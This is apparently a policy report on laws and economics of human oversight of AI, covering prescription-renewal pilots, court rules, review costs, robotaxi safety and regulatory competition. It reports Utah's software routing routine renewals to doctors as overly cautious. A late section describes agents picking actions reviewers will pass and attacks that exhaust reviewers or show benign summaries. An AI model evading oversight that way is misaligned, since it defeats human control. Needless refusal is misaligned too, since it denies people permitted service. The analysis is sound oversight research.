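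| Colombia, courts | Ruling in August 2024, guidelines in December | Judges reason and decide for themselves, and check and disclose any use of AI | Ordinary judicial discipline | In force |

Some of these rules give humans a narrower role than they appear to. SB 1120 bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, but the software can still approve it. The EU AI Act's statement that judging must remain human is in a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but imposes no duty by itself. The binding part of the Act classifies AI that helps judges as high-risk, but excludes administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, from that category.

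Illinois has the strictest of the medical rules. A therapist there can use AI to schedule appointments or, with the client's consent, to transcribe a session, but cannot let it hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, even under supervision. Religious counselling and peer support are exempt. The law applies to services offered as therapy, so it probably doesn't cover someone telling a general chatbot about a divorce.

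China's ban on automatic prescriptions came before the American rules in the table, and the sponsors of those rules were responding to American insurers and chatbots, so it's unlikely that either side copied the other's rules on AI. But both were extending medical licensing, which spread between countries long before computers, so their rules are not wholly independent. American states seem to learn from one another. In mid-2026, for example, Arizona began requiring a medical director to review such denials.

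### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, a company whose AI decides whether a renewal is appropriate. The state allowed this under a programme that suspends certain rules so that companies can test new technology.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out how software renews prescriptions. Patients prove who they are and photograph the bottle or its label. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor,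 and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time.

Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they review every renewal afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a physician's website, describes the first two thresholds as applying to each group of medicines separately, which would keep doctors involved for much longer.

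How doctors already handle renewals helps explain why they were chosen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The software therefore often replaces a hurried approval rather than a careful examination. Officials also considered the shortage of providers, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider.

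The results so far are modest. Over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nonalgorithmic reports, using data that journalists in Utah obtained, that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, said in July that the software had been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial requests to doctors.

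Utah has since gone further. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can issue a first prescription for acne. The app offers only treatments applied to the skin and excludes severe acne. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after the app has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample.

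### Are the mistakes worse?

Utah's choices mostly fit the first explanation. Someone who gets the wrong acne cream can stop using it, and someone who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years is less likely to have a bad reaction than someone starting it. Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines excludes controlled drugs and injections. In May, after criticism from doctors and pharmacists, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For two blood thinners and an anti-clotting drug, it wanted to require questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file.

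The list does not sort drugs very cleanly by risk, though. Officials defended it partly on the grounds that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose dose depends on blood tests. They also conceded that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, and Doctronic may have only the pharmacy history and the patient's answers. Researchers wrote in a JAMA Internal Medicine article, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

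Severity also explains why SB 1120 treats approvals and denials differently. An insurer whose software wrongly approves a scan loses the price of the scan, while a wrongful denial may leave a tumour unnoticed for a year.

Concern about severe errors does not explain the Chinese rules well. The ban on automatic prescriptions covers an online doctor's allergy tablets as well as heart medicine, and the Supreme People's Court requires a human decision even in small claims. A government concerned only with severe errors would have let software decide a dispute over a $200 debt, because an appeal can correct a mistaken ruling there, while nothing can correct a wrongful execution.

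### Someone to discipline

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) traces American medical licensing to the late nineteenth century, when patients faced a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. A licence shows that its holder has met a common standard of training, and the board that granted it can revoke it. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, favours some form of licensing for AI too, with national tests before it treats anyone.

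The need to have someone to discipline for a bad decision explains the blanket rules better than the seriousness of the decisions does. Since 2015, China has held judges responsible for life for the quality of the cases they decide, and the 2022 Opinions place final responsibility on the judge even when AI helped. That system needs a judge to hold responsible in a small-debt case as much as in a murder trial. Illinois similarly keeps therapists fully responsible for anything AI produces for them.

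Utah gave up much of this protection. The state promised not to take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company follows the agreement. Its licensing division also agreed not to discipline any doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber" and who has no contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who had no part in the decision.

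The state could reasonably relax discipline if patients had another way to hold someone responsible. The agreement preserves their right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But officials found that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They asked the company to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. According to Nonalgorithmic, the JAMA researchers reported in late August that the terms still capped damages and required patients to arbitrate individually. Utah seems to have relaxed discipline before making sure that patients could hold the company responsible.

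### Professions defend their work

Professional groups have openly promoted several of these limits. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the therapy law. In Utah, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state on 20 April to suspend Doctronic's trial. The board is only advisory, and the Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for physician oversight.

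*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supplies states with model bills to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to economic interests and concern about jobs. The institute is not a neutral judge of motives, since its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir.

Lobbying shows that a profession wants a rule, but financial incentives are better evidence of why. In Utah, those incentives at first suggest that self-interest was not the reason. Renewing prescriptions is a chore, and a 2024 American Medical Association article, which Doctronic cites in its proposal, advised doctors that they could save two hours a day by renewing medicines once a year. Doctors who cared only about their income should have been glad to hand most of this work to software.

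They may have been looking further ahead. A renewal can lead to a paid appointment. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, also hopes the software will eventually order and interpret tests, so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. Doctors who expect that have a financial reason to oppose even a harmless first step. But Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gives an equally plausible medical reason. When he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their conditions have changed, and he worries about renewing blood thinners for someone who has since developed a stomach ulcer.

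Older disputes give some reason for suspicion. In 2016, the economist Morris Kleiner and three colleagues compared American states that restricted nurse practitioners' work with states that gave them more independence. The restrictions raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, and the team found no sign that the restrictions reduced infant deaths or malpractice costs. Doctors who defended those limits on safety grounds were probably also protecting their income, whether or not they realized it.

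The doctors who lobbied for SB 1120 had a different interest. Most of them treat patients rather than review claims for insurers, and they lose money when an insurer uses software to deny payment. Denials also hurt their patients, so the profession's interest and the public's largely coincide here.

Judges have less income at stake because their salaries don't depend on how many cases they hear, but they do protect their standing. In 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use judges' names to analyse or predict their rulings. In China, most doctors work in public hospitals and have no independent association that could force the health ministry to adopt a ban. Officials still reserved prescriptions for doctors, so such a rule doesn't require professional lobbying.

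Across the seven rules, the need to hold someone accountable best explains why governments reserve whole categories of decisions for humans, while the severity of the possible harm better explains which exceptions they try first. Both explanations largely leave out what patients lose by waiting. A government with too few doctors will find it harder to require a doctor's decision. Utah Department of Commerce officials justified a second trial, which covers renewals of mental health medicines, by estimating that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care.

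### Who really decides?

These rules achieve little if the human only signs off on the software's decision. The clearest evidence that this happens is ProPublica's 2023 report that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software only compared the diagnosis with the procedure, but a doctor's name was on every refusal. Cigna replied that the reviews sped up payment and took place after treatment, so nobody went without care.

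SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need the insurer's computer logs to prove that a review was a formality.

Slower reviewers can also defer to the machine. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from AI. The most experienced group classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. All of the radiologists had looked at the images themselves, so they would have satisfied any of the medical rules above.

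Utah's reviewers look more independent, although Doctronic pays them. They disagreed with about one in eleven of the AI's recommendations to renew, which suggests that they were reading the cases. The company has since cited agreement of 97%. Either figure is reassuring about the average renewal but less so about the last phase of the trial, when doctors check only 5–10% of renewals and the patient may already have the medicine. If doctors would object to 90 of every 1,000 renewals, those checks would find between four and nine of the 90. Most of the objections might be minor. Doctronic's own analyses rated none of the early disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the trial's first few months. But a later review flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns,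 and both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI in those cases.

If people often disagree with a machine, that doesn't prove they review its advice carefully either. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in 2006 that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. So many of the alerts were irrelevant that doctors learned to dismiss them, including some that mattered.

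The evidence from courts is thinner and mixed. Kentucky has required judges to consider a computed risk score in bail decisions since 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that this produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. In Catalonia, by contrast, prison staff changed the risk level that a program called RisCanvi gave to prisoners in only about 3% of cases, according to press reports from 2021. Judges there use those assessments when they decide on parole. The same fear of blame may have made the Kentucky judges ignore the software and the Catalan staff follow it. The judges had to answer for releasing someone dangerous, and a Catalan official who lowered a prisoner's risk level would have taken on a similar responsibility.

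No one has published comparable figures for China. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2022 that judges there had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. If the report was accurate, agreeing with the AI took much less work than disagreeing. The Opinions issued five months later let judges choose whether to use AI, but a busy judge still has good reason to accept a draft that looks right.

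In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic boy's health insurer should not charge his family for treatment, and included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether the judge had made the decision himself. It upheld the procedure in 2024 because it concluded that he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. The test is sensible, but the court could apply it only because the judge had been open about using ChatGPT. If he had asked ChatGPT first and written his own reasons afterwards, the judgment might have looked the same.

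## Which limits last when machines outperform the people who check them?

Utah's doctors check fewer of Doctronic's prescription renewals as the trial goes on. China's top court requires a judge to make the decision, however good the technology becomes. Most limits on machine autonomy fall between these two. Nobody has promised to remove them, but whoever pays for the checking will keep asking whether it is worth the money.

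### What a check is worth

Suppose a person must approve each of a machine's actions. The value of one check is

*V* = *ecH* − *R* − *W*.

*e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the person catches, *H* is the harm per error and *R* is the cost of the review. *W* is the average loss from wrong overrides, in which the person blocks something the machine got right.

This example leaves out *W* at first. If an agent gets 2% of payments wrong, each error does $1,000 of harm and a clerk catches half of them, checking a payment saves $10 on average and is worth a $3 review. If a better agent gets only 0.2% wrong, the check saves $1, less than the review costs. Even a clerk who caught every error would save only $2 per payment. But if each error did $100,000 of harm, a clerk who caught half of them would save $100 per payment, and the review would be worthwhile again.

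| Error rate | Share caught | Harm per error | Saving per check | Worth a $3 review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $10 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 50% | $1,000 | $1 | No |
| 0.2% | 50% | $100,000 | $100 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 5% | $100,000 | $10 | Yes |
| 0.02% | 5% | $100,000 | $1 | No |

Wrong overrides weaken the case for checking. If the clerk blocks 1% of correct payments and each mistake costs $100 in late fees and annoyed suppliers, *W* is about $1 per check. It barely changes as the agent improves, because nearly all the payments were already correct. If the agent gets 0.2% of payments wrong and each error does $1,000 of harm, *W* cancels the whole saving from checking, so the company would gain nothing from the clerk even if the review were free.

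### How many errors do people catch?

People working with a machine often do worse than the machine would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Together they outperformed the person when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

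The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The results varied widely and cover all kinds of joint work, not just people approving a machine's output. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, so a person may be more useful doing a separate part than checking the machine's.

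*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model barely improved diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did better on its own. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Experiments on AI agents more closely resemble the approval that regulators recommend. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated checks did not reveal. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers caught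 more defects than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants caught half the hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of eleven when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. Those eleven cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern is real, people supervising a reliable machine would catch fewer hidden defects, because its visible failures will be far apart.

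People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed more than half of the targets when one item in ten was a target. The share caught, *c*, therefore probably falls along with the error rate, which makes the value of a check fall faster than either. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, a majority vote catches only 35%. Letting any one of them block an action would catch 78%, but it would triple the cost and multiply the wrong overrides.

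Anthropic's experiment on its own product, in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, also shows how little a person may add to an automated reviewer. The automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic reports that people stopped six of those. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Some researchers blame the design of the agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers make users approve one prompt after another without a clear view of what the agent is doing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for users to judge the request. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the files.

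Better displays have not so far made people more reliable at checking machines. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

Another remedy is to ask people to review fewer actions. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. But someone has to choose the right five, and reviewers who labelled 125 actions agreed only moderately on which were risky. Systems also differ in how much checking they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with almost equal accuracy. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's,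 perhaps because the second gave better warning of its own mistakes.

Sending people only the cases that are hard for the machine also has a drawback. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped people when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong, and in those cases people adopted its wrong answer more than half the time.

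### Waymo's record

Robotaxis are a good test of what happens when a machine outperforms people, because Waymo has already removed the driver and publishes its mileage. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. Waymo also found 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, which are the hardest to misreport.

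The human figure comes from police records in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment the reduction would be about 74%, which is still very large.

IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, reached a similar result from a smaller sample. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers judged for themselves which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Other robotaxi companies don't disclose their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

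Neither study compares Waymo's cars with and without a supervisor, as the formula requires, so only a rough estimate is possible. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, one happens about every 1.5 million miles. At an average of 15 mph, a supervisor would ride for about 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, between injury crashes. At $25 an hour, that would cost $2.5 million. If the supervisor prevented half the crashes, each one prevented would cost $5 million, and most injury crashes do far less than $5 million in harm. The supervisor would probably prevent fewer than half, since IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars wears down drivers' attention.

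The average also doesn't show where the car drives badly. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% doesn't cover the freeway work zones where California has complained about its cars. A supervisor could be well worth the wages there. California's order allows Waymo to test on freeways, where the car's record is weakest, with a trained person at the wheel.

### When overriding the machine becomes negligent

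While machines are unreliable, Judge Hand's negligence test often requires a company to keep a person in charge as a precaution. Once a machine is clearly better and cheap to use, the test may require using the machine instead, and a company that keeps a person in charge may have to justify that choice.

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued that American malpractice law would come to require the better diagnostic system, and that a doctor who overrode it would take a "terrible malpractice risk". Suppose that a machine gets 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor 85%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right 77% of the time. A doctor who fears a lawsuit will defer every time, including in the 23% of disagreements in which the doctor is right.

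English law may change more slowly. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. An AI's better average performance is not enough to create a duty to use or follow it. Berz would impose that duty only where institutions have endorsed the AI and doctors have enough information to judge its advice. This is a fair reading of the law, but health services are likely to endorse a system that is clearly better than their doctors, so Berz's conditions may only delay the change that Froomkin and colleagues predict.

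Froomkin and colleagues don't welcome that change. If machines make nearly all diagnoses, the records used to train the next machine will mostly reflect the last one's decisions, and a consistent mistake could go unnoticed for years. They want the law to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis, and accept that this would be expensive. A doctor who adds nothing to one diagnosis may still help someone discover that the machine has long been wrong about a disease. The formula leaves out this benefit because it values each check separately.

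In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott welcomes the change and wants the law to speed it up. Abbott argues that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge people by the computer's standard. Under that standard, a driver who reacted as fast as any human could, but more slowly than a robotaxi would have, might be negligent.

### Cheaper cover for machine driving

Some insurers have begun to charge people more for driving themselves. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade launched a policy that cuts the price per mile by about half while Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on (Insurance Journal, 2026). If a driver pays 10 cents a mile with the system off and 5 cents with it on, using it for 12,000 miles a year saves $600. Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to more Teslas in October.

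Full Self-Driving still requires the driver to watch the road, so Lemonade's discount rewards people for letting the machine drive, but not for leaving it unsupervised. Lemonade's evidence also comes largely from Tesla's data. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurers' trade group, wants credible figures on how often automated cars cause claims and how much those claims cost before companies price automated miles differently.

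Insurers charge more to cover newer machines. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes a Japanese policy for AI robots that costs about 20% more than conventional industrial cover. Better performance should lower such prices as claims data build up. It does much less to reduce correlated losses, because a fault in shared software can still affect every customer at once. Insurers may therefore stop caring whether a person approves each action but keep their caps on total payouts.

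### Buyers, operators and the public

Government procurement rules differ in how they respond to machine performance. An American agency can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk, so it could waive human review once its reviewers do more harm through wrong overrides than they prevent. Canada's requirement that a person decide the most serious cases has no such exception. Bans on installing an agent on office computers should also outlast rules requiring human approval, because they restrict what the agent can reach, and a more capable agent with access to payroll can do more damage.

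Operators have the least reason to wait before removing the person who checks, because as machines improve, doing so saves more time and adds less risk, and nobody has to change a law first. Coding agents have already moved in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms have "independently converged" on oversight that goes beyond approving or rejecting actions. Amazon's platform, for instance, can hand control back to a person to change the details of an action before it goes ahead. Other methods include reviewing a plan in advance and redirecting an agent mid-task. "Independently" may be too strong, since these companies read one another's work, but each had its own reason to change once its users stopped reading the approval prompts.

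Public anger depends more on how many failures people see than on how many happen per mile. Waymo plans to have five times as many cars. If each drives as far and crashes as often per mile as now, there will be five times as many injury crashes. Waymo warns that incidents can seem to be increasing while the rate falls. Passengers can film a car driving through traffic cones, but not the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars have avoided. Of the five pressures, public anger will probably weaken most slowly as machines improve, and it may grow for a while.

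As machines become more capable, liability, insurance, operators' incentives and sometimes purchasing thus work against requiring human approval for each action. The reasons for limiting access hardly change, and even a very good machine can still fail in ways that its average performance does not reveal.

### Rare, shared and deliberate failures

A low error rate is weak evidence of how bad the worst error would be. The formula accounts for rare disasters if *H* is large enough, as with the $100,000 payments, but someone has to estimate *H* for an event that may never have happened. A company that has made a million successful payments could easily set *H* too low.

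Shared failures are hard to catch by reviewing one action at a time. If a faulty update makes an agent pay 10,000 suppliers twice, each payment may look normal to the clerk who approves it. Someone watching the daily total would notice at once. Checking a sample might not help, because the second payment to a supplier looks the same as the first.

Deliberate failures violate the formula's assumption that errors are accidents. An attacker who controls an agent, or an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it, can choose the actions that a reviewer is most likely to pass. Reviewers then catch a smaller share of harmful actions as the machine gets better at making them look routine, and its good record on ordinary work doesn't predict these failures. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking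 summaries. Keeping the agent away from anything valuable is a better defence because it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the attack.

### Stopping the machine and answering for it

Approving each of a machine's actions costs more as the number of actions grows, but the cost of being able to stop the machine mostly stays the same. If each approval costs $3, approving a million payments a year costs $3 million. Suppose instead that a small team costing $200,000 a year watches the totals and can halt the agent at any time. If there is a 10% chance each year of a fault that would lose $5 million, and the team can prevent half the loss, it saves an average of $250,000 a year, more than its cost. If the agent made ten million payments a year, approval would cost $30 million, while the team would still be worth having.

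Such a team also has an easier job than the clerk. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily dealt with defects once a failed check revealed them. An alarm that goes off when payments double gives the team the same kind of signal.

Stopping a machine works only if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to act. It doesn't help with a single large, irreversible transfer, so the requirement for human approval should last longest for such payments. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was when robotaxis halted on Wuhan's elevated roads, so anyone who can stop a car also needs a way to get it off the road.

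The duty to answer for a machine doesn't depend on anyone catching its errors. A company that must compensate victims pays less as its machine improves, so the duty gives it little reason to abandon a good machine. Rules that reserve a decision for a person to keep someone accountable, such as China's for judges, don't depend on catching errors either. But they have a drawback that compensation doesn't, because if software came to judge better than people, litigants would suffer when judges wrongly overrode it.

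Even the duty to pay compensation could weaken. Suppliers might now have to pay without being at fault, but Abbott would reward those whose machines are safer than a reasonable person by making them liable only for negligence. A pedestrian hit by a very safe car would then have to prove that it had driven unreasonably, and would get nothing from its maker for an accident that was nobody's fault. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a manufacturer owes compensation for a defect even if its cars crash far less often than people do.

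## Which limits give way when companies and states compete?

When a competitor drops its human checks, a company or state may drop its own, even if they are worth keeping. A bank may dismiss clerks who catch expensive mistakes if it is losing customers to a rival that pays out in seconds. Governments face a similar choice when they fear that limits that apply only at home will benefit investors or a foreign army.

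### Two companies and a penalty

Suppose two companies use AI agents to sell the same service, and each decides whether a person must approve what its agent does. If both require approval, each gets 0. If only one drops the requirement, it works faster and gains 8, while its rival loses 5. If both drop it, the gains cancel. A company that drops the requirement also expects to pay *L* in liability for the extra accidents, whether or not its rival does the same. The table gives one company's result.

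| | Rival keeps checks | Rival removes checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps checks | 0 | −5 |
| Company removes checks | 8 − *L* | −*L* |

If *L* is below 5, each company does better by removing its checks whatever its rival does, so both remove them and both lose *L* without gaining an advantage. If *L* is between 5 and 8, a company gains by removing its checks only while its rival keeps its own. One company removes them, and the other accepts a loss of 5 because it would lose more by following. If *L* is above 8, neither removes them. They need no agreement or trust, because a company that removed its checks alone would be worse off.

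*L* depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of paying it. A fine of 100 that a company has a 4% chance of paying comes to 4 on average, so both companies remove their checks. A fine of 30 with a one-in-three chance comes to 10, so both keep them. A penalty that is large enough and likely enough can therefore sustain a limit that the companies never discussed.

The penalty also has to grow as agents become more useful. If their usefulness doubles, so that the 8 and the 5 rise to 16 and 10, a penalty of 9 no longer stops either company.

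A limit also comes under pressure when the penalty applies to only one competitor. Say that a company at home expects to pay 10 for removing its checks, while a foreign rival expects to pay nothing. The rival removes its checks. The home company keeps its own, because it loses 5 by keeping them and would lose 10 by removing them. If its government abolished the penalty, both companies would remove their checks, the gains would cancel and the home company would be 5 better off. It therefore has a reason to lobby for abolition, even if it would have been content with the limit in a market without the rival.

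The game leaves out customers, who may benefit from lower prices or faster service when both companies drop their checks. A penalty far above the harm caused by removing the checks would lead companies to keep clerks they don't need. The case for a high *L* depends on how strong the evidence is that the checks prevent harm.

### Environmental rules got stricter

Fears of a race to the bottom are much older than AI. If strict pollution rules make steel more expensive to produce, governments that trade with one another might keep weakening their rules to protect their own steelmakers.

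Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, tested this on 40 policies, ranging from limits on lead in petrol to targets for recycling glass, in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. On average, 11% of the countries had a given policy in 1970 and 78% had it in 2000, and the limits themselves became tighter. The team then compared all 276 pairs of countries to find what made their policies grow more alike. Heavy trade between two countries had no significant effect, but shared membership of the European Union or other international bodies did, partly through binding rules and partly through the contact that membership brought.

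The study's closest comparison to requiring a person to approve an agent's payments is the set of rules on factories that discharge heavy metals into rivers. Both govern how a company does its work. A race to the bottom should have been easiest to find in the factory rules, because they raise the cost of production and no international law required them during the study. Instead, they became stricter, and Hungary copied Germany's limits.

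The study by Holzinger and colleagues of environmental laws in 24 countries is limited evidence about how competition affects rules for AI agents. Environmental policy barely existed in 1970, so it had little room to weaken. The researchers cite work on taxes in which competition did drive the changes. They also suggest that governments may have agreed on common environmental rules because they saw a race to the bottom coming. Governments have far fewer binding agreements on AI agents than they had on car exhausts. China was not among the countries studied. The study also did not cover enforcement, where the researchers thought a race to the bottom might still exist, since a government can adopt a strict rule for its reputation and then let factories ignore it.

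The results also fit poorly with the idea that similar problems produce similar rules without coordination. Pollution pressure and public demand at home explained little of the convergence, though the measures were rough (population density stood in for one kind of pressure). International links explained much more. One result does fit independent choice, or at least loose imitation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two countries by 2000 was 0.65 for whether a policy existed, but only 0.33 for its exact settings.

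### Europe postpones its duties

The EU's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI was due to apply from 2 August 2026. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that on 29 June the member states gave final approval to a delay. Stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products have until August 2028.

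Supporters gave two reasons for the delay. According to Pinsent Masons, it was meant to give officials time to write the standards and guidelines that companies need in order to comply. ComplexDiscovery reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish politician who helped steer the change through the European Parliament, presented it as a way to keep technology companies building and staying in Europe.

Both reasons are probably sincere. The standards were late, but if competition had been the only reason, legislators could have weakened the oversight requirement itself, and they kept it with a fixed date. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the same law added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. During the sixteen-month delay, a company can use ranking software without the oversight that the AI Act will require. Legislators would find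 it much harder to blame a second postponement on missing guidelines.

### Washington against the states

Colorado gave up more. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on AI, which required companies to manage the risk of discrimination when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately complained about its complexity. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and on 14 May, before the original law took effect, Polis signed a replacement. His office said the new law would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship" (MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026)).

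Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Colorado no longer requires companies to run risk-management programmes or assess a system's effects in advance. But a person turned down with the help of software can still ask a human to reconsider. That reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the software. On paper, this is a stricter description of human review than most governments have produced.

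Companies, however, owe the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law had required human review on appeal where it was technically feasible, so a company could refuse only if it was unable to provide a reviewer. Now it can argue that a reviewer costs too much. If software decides a loan application for $2 and a proper review costs $60, that argument will get easier to make as the software improves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, so *L* in the two-company game is low.

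The federal government joined xAI's case in April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently its first attempt to strike down a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order on the subject. The reason for the campaign is openly competitive. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January from the attorney general, set up a team whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of "global AI dominance". Yet Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that a department official accused Colorado of making companies put "woke DEI ideology" into their products, and the department's complaint had little to do with human review.

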